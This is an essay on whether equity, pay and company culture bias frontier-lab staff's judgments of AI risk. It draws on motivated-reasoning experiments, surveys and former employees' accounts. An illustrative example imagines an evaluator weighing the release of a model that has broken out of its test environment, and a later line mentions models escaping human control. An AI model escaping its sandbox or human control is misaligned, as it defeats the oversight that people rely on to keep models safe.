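# Do pay and company culture bend AI lab employees' judgments of AI risk?

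## What is the worry, and how could anyone tell whether a judgment has been bent?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Some of their employees work full time on assessing how dangerous those models are. These employees see the systems earlier and more closely than almost anyone else, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they are also paid by companies that gain when development continues. Critics, including some former employees, argue that this position bends their judgment, so that they think the risks are smaller, or that their own company handles them better, than they would if they worked elsewhere.

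It is hard to test whether pay and company culture have biased an employee's judgment of AI risk. An employee who sounds calm may be biased, but she may also be right, she may have been just as calm before the company hired her, or she may be frightened and keeping it to herself. Any of these could explain a gap between what insiders and outsiders say about the risk, so the gap alone doesn't show bias.

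### Who judges risk inside a lab, and how the labs pay them

A risk evaluator, as the term is used here, is any employee whose judgment helps decide whether a model is safe to train or release, including the executives who make the final decision. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) gives some idea of their job titles. It reproduces the list of people who signed a public statement of the same name by employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories include OpenAI's head of safety, a security engineer for "frontier risk evals" at Meta, and Anthropic's lead for alignment stress-testing (alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend).

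AI lab employees assess the risks of their own company's models, and their judgments can affect whether the company slows or continues its work. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that it need not pause work on its most capable models so long as it followed the safeguards set out there.

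Risk evaluators receive a salary and, commonly, equity, meaning shares in their employer or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Unlike a salary, equity ties an employee's wealth to the company's value, and the sums can be large at a company like Anthropic, which was approaching a stock-market listing in September 2026. Promised equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule. If a grant vests evenly over four years, someone who resigns after one year keeps a quarter of it and forfeits the rest. An evaluator who concludes that the company should stop, and that she should therefore leave, would lose her unvested equity by resigning.

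That is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person's duty to judge fairly competes with a personal stake in the result. The term describes the person's position, whatever they believe. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict of interest even if she would have ruled the same way without them.

### How a wish could become a belief

In epistemic capture, a person's beliefs gradually bend towards those that suit the organisation they depend on. It doesn't require lying. One possible cause is motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want, usually without noticing.

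*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the classic account by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, distinguishes two kinds of goal that people bring to a problem. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and use them to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. If they can't build one, they often have to give up the conclusion. But they don't notice that their search was lopsided, or that with a different wish they might have built an equally good case for the opposite view. Kunda's example is a person who wants to believe she will succeed academically and recalls more of her past successes than of her failures.

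A risk evaluator might want a model to be released even though it has broken out of its test environment. She remembers that an earlier model did something similar without causing harm, and that the test was rather artificial. Both points may be true, and a neutral colleague might make them too, but the colleague would also remember the cases that point the other way. Someone who reads the evaluator's reasoning carefully may therefore still miss the bias, because the fault lies in what she didn't think to look up.

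In Kunda's account, people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, so motivated reasoning should have the most room where the evidence is ambiguous. A failed safety test with a clear threshold leaves little room for it, but estimating the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe leaves a lot, because there are no past cases to count.

Some of the experiments that Kunda reviewed offer hope that bias can be reduced. People who knew they would have to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully and showed less of several common biases, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. Unlike lab employees, however, the participants had no stake in the answer.

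Kunda also acknowledged a problem that the field had faced since the 1970s. Critics had shown that they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without any motive. For example, people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed. The problem is worse when studying lab employees, because no experimenter randomly assigns people to work at OpenAI.

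### Four explanations for a calm insider

If lab staff do give lower estimates of catastrophe than outsiders, there are several possible explanations. Working at a lab may have bent their beliefs. There may be a selection effect, where less worried people are more likely to join and more worried people are more likely to leave, without the job changing anyone's mind. Insiders may know something reassuring. Or they may have the same fears as everyone else but keep quiet about them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern over the course of a person's career.

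| Explanation | When a person joins | While they stay | When they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent beliefs | They start level with comparable outsiders | Their private estimate drifts down, without evidence that would move an outsider | It drifts back up, perhaps slowly and in part |
| Selection effect | They were calmer already | Nobody changes their mind; the average falls as worried colleagues quit | The leaver was worried before resigning and stays so |
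| Better knowledge | They start level with comparable outsiders | Their estimate falls when they see inside evidence, as an outsider's would | It stays down until the knowledge goes out of date |
| Silence | Their public estimate falls and their private one does not | They give higher numbers anonymously than under their own name | Their public estimate rises to meet the private one |

The least certain of these predictions is that a bent judgment will shift back after an employee leaves. She may still own vested shares and see old colleagues socially, and she keeps the arguments she developed while employed, so her judgment could stay bent.

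Some evidence suggests that selection, knowledge and silence are all possible explanations. On selection, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median answer for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers in a 2023 survey had given a median of 5% to a nearly identical question. The wording, answer format and date differed somewhat, but so large a gap is surely due in part to who chose to attend. If people's views can affect so strongly whether they attend an event, they can also affect which career they choose.

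Insiders also see things that outsiders cannot. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's staff heavily used a model that the company had no plans to release. It is less clear that such knowledge makes people calmer. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That counts somewhat against the idea that well-informed people worry less, but worried people are also more likely to read the safety literature, and knowing the literature is different from knowing a lab's internal test results.

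As for silence, akrolsmir counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. But the other 867 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, gave their names, so whatever keeps lab staff quiet does not affect all of them.

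### An invented example: 10% and 30%

In a hypothetical example, lab staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average, and comparable outsiders put it at 30%. Any one of the four explanations could account for the whole gap.

- *Bent beliefs.* Every recruit arrives at 30%. Over three years of stock grants and team lunches, the average slides to 10%, though nobody has learned anything that would move an outsider.
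- *Selection effect.* Half of all qualified people say 10% and half say 50%, which averages to 30%. Only those who say 10% take lab jobs. The labs hire few enough people that the outside average barely moves, and nobody changes their mind about anything.
- *Better knowledge.* Recruits arrive at 30%, read the internal test results and revise to 10%. Outsiders would do the same if they could read them.
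- *Silence.* Staff believe 30% and say 10%.

The real answer could of course be a mixture. One can write the gap as a sum:

gap = selection + silence + knowledge + bending

A survey taken on a single day supplies the left-hand side, 20 points, and nothing else. That is one equation with four unknowns.

Suppose researchers spend years following people who later join a lab and a comparison group who never do. Before joining, the future employees average 24% and the comparison group 30%, so selection accounts for 6 points. Three years later, the employees say 10% in public and 14% anonymously, so silence accounts for 4 points. The remaining 10 points, from 24% to 14%, are a real change of mind due to some combination of knowledge and bending. The comparison group stayed at 30%, so the change did not come from news that reached everyone.

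Then the employees leave, and a year later their average is 21%. Seven of the 10 points have disappeared, as we would expect if the job had bent their judgment, and the 3 that remain look more like the effect of knowledge. This last step is the least reliable. Inside knowledge goes out of date, bent beliefs can persist, and some people resign because they have already grown more worried. Recording each employee's estimate shortly before they resign would help with that last problem. It would also help to show outsiders the inside evidence under a confidentiality agreement and see whether their estimates change too.

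All of these measurements are needed to tell the explanations apart. Without the one taken before people join, a 6-point difference caused by selection would look like a change of mind. Without the anonymous answers, employees who keep quiet about their views would seem not to hold them. And if the researchers lose track of people who quit, the average among those who remain can fall even though no one's judgment has changed.

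### What surveys by employer have found

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20%. He then asked how likely it was that AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended would have that effect. The median answer was 30%.

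Only 27 respondents named an employer, of whom six named OpenAI and none named DeepMind. These are the results by employer for the question about AI systems not doing what people intended.

| Employer named | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 26% | 21% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI (or UC Berkeley) and Open Philanthropy | 16 | 25% | 30% |
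| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |

The OpenAI respondents are much calmer than those from MIRI. Whether they are calmer than the other outsiders depends on whether one uses the mean or the median, and with six people neither deserves much weight. Bensinger cautioned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. He also sent the questions to people who had recently left OpenAI, which could have been a very useful comparison, but the published answers do not identify them.

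More recent numbers make it doubtful that insiders sound calmer at all. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 survey with the 5% median, covered 2,778 AI researchers in general. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes two prominent insiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These are two individuals who chose to speak, and they answered different questions, so their figures shouldn't be averaged. Still, insiders seem more alarmed than the typical machine-learning researcher, though calmer than MIRI, so anyone who claims a gap needs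 to say which outsiders they mean.

Larger comparisons have mostly covered topics other than danger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gathered forecasts from 339 experts and found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the early questions were about topics such as electricity use and mathematical ability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* treats employees of AI companies as a separate group and compares them with economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%. Since AI companies profit from high expectations, that agreement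 is mild evidence against a general tendency among employees to believe whatever suits their employer, though it doesn't address their judgments of danger.

The expert panel answered that question in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The institute's summary does not break down the forecasts by employer.

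Even a good survey of employees' probability estimates could miss the bias that critics worry about most. Pay and culture could bend a person's judgment about what follows from a high estimate without changing the estimate itself. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said his former colleagues understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would behave as responsibly. Such employees might put the probability of catastrophe at 25% before, during and after their time at the lab. Researchers would also have to ask them whether their company's work makes catastrophe more or less likely.

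No published study has measured the same people's views of AI risk before, during and after employment at a frontier lab. The closest alternative is an expert panel in which the same members make forecasts repeatedly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, members again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute could begin the missing study by repeating its catastrophe questions in the same way and recording who had changed jobs in between. However, the panel has 20 members at the leading companies, and the study would need many more.

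## Does a financial stake in the lab change what its staff believe?

Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, gave the basic reason to suspect that equity affects judgments of risk. He observed that nearly all employees of AI companies receive a substantial part of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose a lot of money by doing so.

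The argument depends on a guess about how a delay would affect the share price. A long halt would surely hurt a company that makes its money by selling access to its newest models. A short delay might not, and it could even protect the share price if the model would otherwise have caused an expensive disaster. The conflict of interest is strongest when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders or would come after the evaluator had sold her shares. A shareholder can lose no more than her shares are worth, however many other people the model harms.

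### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's shares had no public price when Scholl wrote. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the first close and nearer $1 trillion by late November. Much of that apparent drop probably comes from different ways of counting shares, since *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gave $1.27 trillion for the same close. The share price fell by about 16%, to $81.91 on 24 November, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). By 4 December it had risen to $91.88, according to *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026).

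EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the prospectus lists 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to people who stay long enough. At $83 a share, the two were worth $232.5 billion before tax and the cost of exercising the options. That averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, but the prospectus doesn't show who holds what, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, gives a lower count of at least 400 for the richest group.

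Unvested stock matters most to an evaluator who is thinking of resigning. None of the restricted stock units had met their length-of-service condition by the day of the listing. At $83 each, they were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee on average. Staff also can't quickly turn the rest of their stock into cash. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings.

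Anthropic accepts that financial independence matters for at least one group, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, says that the trust will choose a majority of the board and that the trustees should be "financially disinterested". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees, who have a very large financial stake in the company, can together overrule the trust.

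The company also seems worried about attracting people who come for the money. It asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, according to Fore in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. But a candidate who came for the money could still give a noble answer.

### What an unwelcome judgment could cost

In 2024 a commenter under Scholl's post guessed that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. As an illustration, an evaluator earning $850,000 on those terms would receive about $567,000 a year in equity, or $2.27 million over four years. If a delay to a new model cut the share price by 20%, she would lose about $453,000 on that four-year total. If she had pledged half of her equity to charity, her personal loss would be about $227,000.

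But that is what the delay costs her, not what her advice costs her. If the company would have delayed the model anyway, she loses the money whatever she says. If it would ignore her, she can say what she likes and lose nothing. What counts is how much her advice changes the probability of a delay:

expected loss = value of equity × fall in share price × change in the probability of a delay

| How much her advice raises the chance of a delay | Expected loss | Expected loss with half pledged |
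|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $4,500 | $2,300 |
| 10 percentage points | $45,000 | $23,000 |
| 100 percentage points (she alone decides) | $453,000 | $227,000 |

A junior evaluator whose report is one of thirty therefore has a much weaker incentive than the size of her holdings suggests. The same is not true of the people at the top, since a co-founder's view could well settle the matter. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, a 20% fall would cost each of them about $4 billion, or $800 million if they treat the 80% of their equity that they have promised to give away as already gone.

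The junior evaluator's position changes if her doubts are large enough to make her resign. If she received her whole four-year grant when she joined and it vests evenly, leaving after one year would cost her $1.7 million, whether or not she persuaded anybody. She therefore risks far more money by seriously doubting the whole enterprise than by having a small doubt about one release.

These sums are also out of date for Anthropic. A 20% fall in the value of the average award of $43.9 million would cost an employee $8.8 million, nearly twenty times the loss in the illustration.

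### Experiments on money and judgment

An incentive to believe something doesn't necessarily produce the belief. Experimenters have tested whether it does by randomly assigning people financial stakes, which removes the selection effect that makes lab employees hard to study.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes the best-known of these experiments. Participants read the papers from a real lawsuit in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers assigned each participant to play one of the two. Pairs bargained over a settlement for small sums of real money, and if they failed to agree, a judge's award decided the matter. Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed the judge's award, with a cash bonus for a close guess. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average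 than those playing the driver, although both groups had read the same papers.

A later version with 94 pairs showed that the bias arose mainly when people read the case already knowing their roles. Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading, and their guesses differed by about $18,600. The difference was only about $6,900 for the other half, who learned their roles afterwards. Only 6% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of those who knew their roles first. The result fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, and it is a concern for lab evaluators, who know who employs them long before they see the test results.

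Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied a position closer to an evaluator's in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants read about a fictional company for sale, some as the seller's auditors and others as the buyer's. They first gave a public valuation that could help their client. They then gave a private one, and were paid according to how closely it matched the view of impartial experts. The private valuations still favoured the client, which suggests that the auditors had come to believe what they said. An earlier article on this research, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), reported that the private valuations of the sellers' auditors averaged 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors.

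The same article describes a test of 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm. They judged several ambiguous sets of accounts, and were 30% more likely to approve them when they imagined that the company under audit had hired them. Their expertise did not prevent this bias. But the client was imaginary, so the auditors stood to gain nothing. Imagining that they worked for the company was enough to sway them, so money can't explain all of the bias in such experiments.

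Guy Mayraz isolated the effect of money better in *Wishful Thinking* (2011). His participants looked at charts of past prices and predicted a later one. All of them earned more for an accurate prediction, but some also earned more if the price turned out high and others if it turned out low. They had no client or team to be loyal to, but those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones.

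Not every experiment finds this. In *Belief Updating* (2021), Kai Barron gave participants a financial stake in one of two possible states of the world, then showed them signals about which was true. They did not give more weight to good news than to bad. One likely reason is that Barron told them exactly how reliable each signal was, whereas a price chart or a bundle of legal papers leaves much more room for interpretation. The evidence on whether a new model might one day escape human control also leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

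The participants in these experiments spent about an hour on a problem they would never see again, for a few dollars. A lab evaluator has millions of dollars at stake and years to get used to a convenient view. She also has expert colleagues who check her work, a reputation to lose and, if the worst fears are right, her own life to protect. Some of these differences should make the bias larger and others smaller. The experiments give good reason to expect a bias in the employer's favour where evidence is ambiguous, but they don't justify applying the auditors' 30% to a lab's estimate of catastrophe.

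Evidence from finance involves stakes closer in size to those at the labs. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crash. If the managers had privately known that house prices were about to fall, they should have sold their own homes or put off buying. But they did no better with their own houses than lawyers and stock analysts did, so they seem to have sincerely believed in the market their pay depended on. The pay may not have produced that belief, since optimists may have been more likely to enter the business.

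### What lab employees think of their own equity

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic on the character of its AI model, Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). In a comment on the post, Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity when he might one day have to conclude that further training or release was unsafe.

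An Anthropic employee who holds equity wrote that it doesn't affect their decisions much. They couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. They had found it easy to pledge half of the equity to charity, and said they would put far more effort into reducing their taxes if its value really drove their decisions. They thought social surroundings distorted people's views far more, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect as equity.

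Another commenter replied that never having thought about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect, because people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. The commenter is right, since people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning. The employee conceded that outsiders had reason to doubt them, but pointed out that they had given other reasons too.

The argument about taxes is the strongest of these because it concerns behaviour, which other people could in principle check. It isn't conclusive, since a person can be careless with her tax return and still be glad when the company does well. The employee also admitted that their colleagues hold far more equity and want to give much of it to similar causes, which gave the employee a strong charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed whatever happened to their own shares. If so, money may have a large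 effect even when one person's own equity has a small one. An evaluator may want the share price to rise so that more money goes to malaria patients, and that motive is harder to distrust than greed.

Carlsmith conceded that the conflict of interest is real, that it is greatest for a company's leaders, and that refusing equity would remove much of it, though fear of losing a salary can also bias people. But he said he would not turn down that much money lightly. He wanted to be able to donate, and he also listed security, freedom in his later career, the ability to fund his own projects and help for his family. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up if his role or the wider situation changed.

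He openly admitted that some of these reasons were selfish. His plan relies on him to notice when the equity has become a problem, but the equity may be influencing his judgment. The equity will also be harder to give up if the shares have risen by then.

Another comment in the thread suggested that equity might sometimes help, because an employee who urges colleagues to accept a costly delay may persuade them more easily if she can say that she will lose money too. But this only helps her convince others after she has reached the alarming conclusion herself.

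### Are the pessimists paid for their conclusions too?

Some people who dislike accusations of motivated reasoning reply that the critics are open to the same charge. The usual target is MIRI, whose donors give because they fear AI. In a dispute over an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly tries to speed up AI, one commenter put the annual pay of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, at $600,000 and that of Nate Soares, its president, at $235,000. The commenter argued that if the two announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would stop and they would lose their jobs.

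That is a conflict of interest, and people who apply Scholl's argument to Anthropic should accept it. Its strength depends on what Soares and Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere. Soares was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined MIRI. Another commenter said that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks, started at $310,000 to $460,000 plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. On those figures, Soares gives up money by working at MIRI. The charge is stronger against Yudkowsky, whose career has centred on this subject, though his defenders think he could earn as much as a writer.

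Yudkowsky answered that he had changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards AI, that work on safety might need to come first. In the early 2020s he declared that technical safety research would not succeed in time, and MIRI largely turned to warning the public. He also said that he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. The 2001 conversation is good evidence that he will risk displeasing a funder. However, both changes were towards greater alarm, and he has not yet had to tell today's donors that he has become less alarmed.

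A co-founder of Mechanize defended himself by pointing out that he had argued against AI pessimism for years before he could profit from doing so. Anyone who accepts this defence should also accept it from many people at Anthropic, since most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan notes, and were worried about AI before they owned any shares. But the defence only shows that money did not create people's original views. Money may still stop them from abandoning those views when the evidence changes.

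MIRI is a better comparison for a lab employee's salary than for her equity. Yudkowsky's pay does not rise each time a forecast of doom gains support, whereas an Anthropic employee's wealth changes with every day's trading. MIRI also has no power to release a model. If its leaders do exaggerate, that is a reason to trust MIRI less, but it doesn't make the labs more trustworthy or guarantee that the truth lies halfway between the two.

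### People who gave up the money

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September 2026, had worked there for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees had to stay for six months before any of their stock vested, so he gave up stock he could have had by waiting two more months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but this doesn't discredit his warning, because telling the public that the whole industry was dangerous could hardly have helped OpenAI's value.

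Coxon's case shows that the prospect of a fortune does not keep everyone from becoming alarmed about AI risk. It can't show how often money has that effect, because the employees it affects this way don't resign over safety or give interviews about it. The timing of other resignations is still suggestive. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their stock had vested. They may have needed years to become worried, or they may have been worried earlier and waited, in which case the money affected when they left and not what they believed.

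Daniel Kokotajlo's case is often told alongside Coxon's, but he faced a different kind of pressure. He left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. That May, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company's exit papers asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to the New York Times. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the promise, so he kept his equity.

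Kokotajlo had already made up his mind about OpenAI when it presented him with that agreement. The threat to his equity gave him a reason to keep quiet but didn't give him any reason to feel reassured. Its effect on belief would have been indirect, through the staff who stayed. Those who never hear why worried colleagues resigned have less evidence to make them question their own calm, even if their own shares don't influence them.

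## Do colleagues and a sense of mission change what staff believe?

The Anthropic employee who thought that equity barely affected their decisions also guessed that social surroundings distort people's views far more. The experiment on professional auditors gives that guess some support, since just imagining a client swayed them. Lab employees have real colleagues, whom they see every day and often admire. Many also accept a mission narrative, a company's account of why its work is good for the world. Anthropic's is roughly that someone will soon build extremely powerful AI, so it is better to have careful people at the front.

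People who are loyal to their employer are usually tempted to play down the dangers of what they make. But staff who accept Anthropic's account can feel more obliged to build AI because they are terrified of it.

### How staying ahead becomes a duty

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a team working on its internal research infrastructure. About three months after he quit, Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, described how this sense of obligation can bend people's judgment. He believes that the company's founding premise was sincere and that it selects for altruistic staff, and his argument depends on their altruism. It goes roughly like this:

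1. An employee believes that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good with powerful AI.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead is therefore good for the world, and she has a moral reason to help it stay there.
3. Compromises on safety become easier to justify if they stop the company from falling behind.
4. But all of this rests on the rivals being worse. The more charitably she sees them, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's own speed.
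5. Evidence that a rival is acting in good faith is therefore unwelcome, because it suggests that the work she is proud of may have done harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the fourth step. Suppose an employee thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if her own lab is first to build superhuman AI, and 40% if a rival is. Suppose also that her lab's decision to compete makes it 30 percentage points more likely to be first.

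reduction in risk = increase in the chance of being first × (risk if a rival is first − risk if her lab is first)

That is 30% of 20 points, or 6 points. If her lab also adds 4 points of risk by making everyone hurry, it still does more good than harm. Then the rival does something responsible, and she lowers her estimate of its risk from 40% to 30%. Her lab now reduces risk by 3 points, which is less than the 4 points it adds, so she ought to conclude that it should stop racing.

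If she instead learns that AI is more dangerous no matter who builds it, and adds 10 points to both figures, the reduction is still 6 points. She can become much more afraid of AI without any new reason to doubt her employer. Thinking well of a rival would weaken her position far more.

Zarkesh cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses as an example of unwelcome good faith. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, and so how far its basic training has come. Labs guard them closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would publish theirs. Zarkesh calls the decision an olive branch and worries that Anthropic will find it hard to return that trust. But he accepts that OpenAI may expect to benefit from an agreement based on this measure. An Anthropic employee who is suspicious of the gesture therefore isn't necessarily biased.

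Distrust of OpenAI is strong at the top of Anthropic. A profile of Dario Amodei in The Information, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), reports that he has long feared that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Some people inside Anthropic joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", which suggests that they have noticed the possible bias.

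The belief that Anthropic is the better lab could also be true. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Zarkesh gives a reason staff would keep believing their company is better even if that stopped being true, but he hasn't shown that the belief is false.

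His best evidence is his own experience. He had begun to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world before he resigned, but he says he didn't fully appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left. We would expect this if the job had bent his beliefs. But in the three months after he left, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, so he may have absorbed their views as he had once absorbed his colleagues'. He also had a new motive to doubt Anthropic, since people who leave a job like that would like to think they were right to. Nobody recorded what he believed in 2024, so we can compare his present opinion only with his memory of what he thought then.

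### Losing every argument

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls a different experience, in a junior role at the company between October 2022 and May 2023. By about his second month, Anthropic's main line of safety research didn't make sense to him, and he couldn't see how its methods would work on much more powerful systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leadership responded well to criticism, and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he decided to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts.

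In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy. He had a gut feeling that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments, and he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better ones.

Vendrov wasn't obviously reasoning badly. A newcomer who disagrees with forty clever people should take seriously the possibility that they are right. But if the company hired them partly because they already agreed with its approach, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of forty people who reached the same view separately. His colleagues were also well practised at defending that approach, while Vendrov had to develop the opposing case by himself, so he could have lost every argument even if he was right.

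Colleagues can discourage dissent without forbidding it. Vendrov remembers a lunch at which somebody said that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The teammate faced no other consequence, but a new employee could learn from a few such moments which remarks colleagues welcome.

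Vendrov is careful about how much he claims. He wrote down very little at the time, gives the gist of conversations rather than the exact words, and says he remembers emotionally intense moments best. He had arrived after a break-up and was still somewhat burned out from running a start-up. He says he is not describing what Anthropic is like and has very little idea what has happened there since.

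His story is also better evidence that people keep quiet about their doubts than that their beliefs become distorted. He stopped trusting his doubts, but they never went away. A colleague might still have taken his silence for agreement and felt a little surer of her own view. In that way a group can become more confident than most of its members would be if they knew what the others thought.

### What the company selects for

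Anthropic has tried to hire people who share its outlook. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos. Amodei addresses the whole staff twice a month, in talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". According to the Post, his talks, essays and memos have made several beliefs seem obvious inside the company, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. A former employee described the attitude as putting on capes, on the reasoning that because Anthropic is responsible, it is responsible for Anthropic to gain more power.

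But recruits had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. One hiring manager described it in a text message to an unsuccessful candidate as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. Because hiring selects so strongly for culture, the Post's report is good evidence that Anthropic's staff share an outlook but weak evidence that working there produces it.

Selection may be getting less effective. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei worries new hires aren't there for the mission. If he is right, the mission narrative should influence them less than it influenced the roughly forty people Vendrov joined, and money may influence them more.

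Some campaigners against the labs claim that working at one changes people too gradually for them to notice. They are sceptical of recruits who expect to make a lab safer from within. Such recruits tend to think about how much they will influence their colleagues and overlook how much their colleagues will influence them. Any influence one employee exerts is received by another, so the average employee is influenced as much as she influences others. A junior recruit at a company of 5,300 people will probably be influenced much more.

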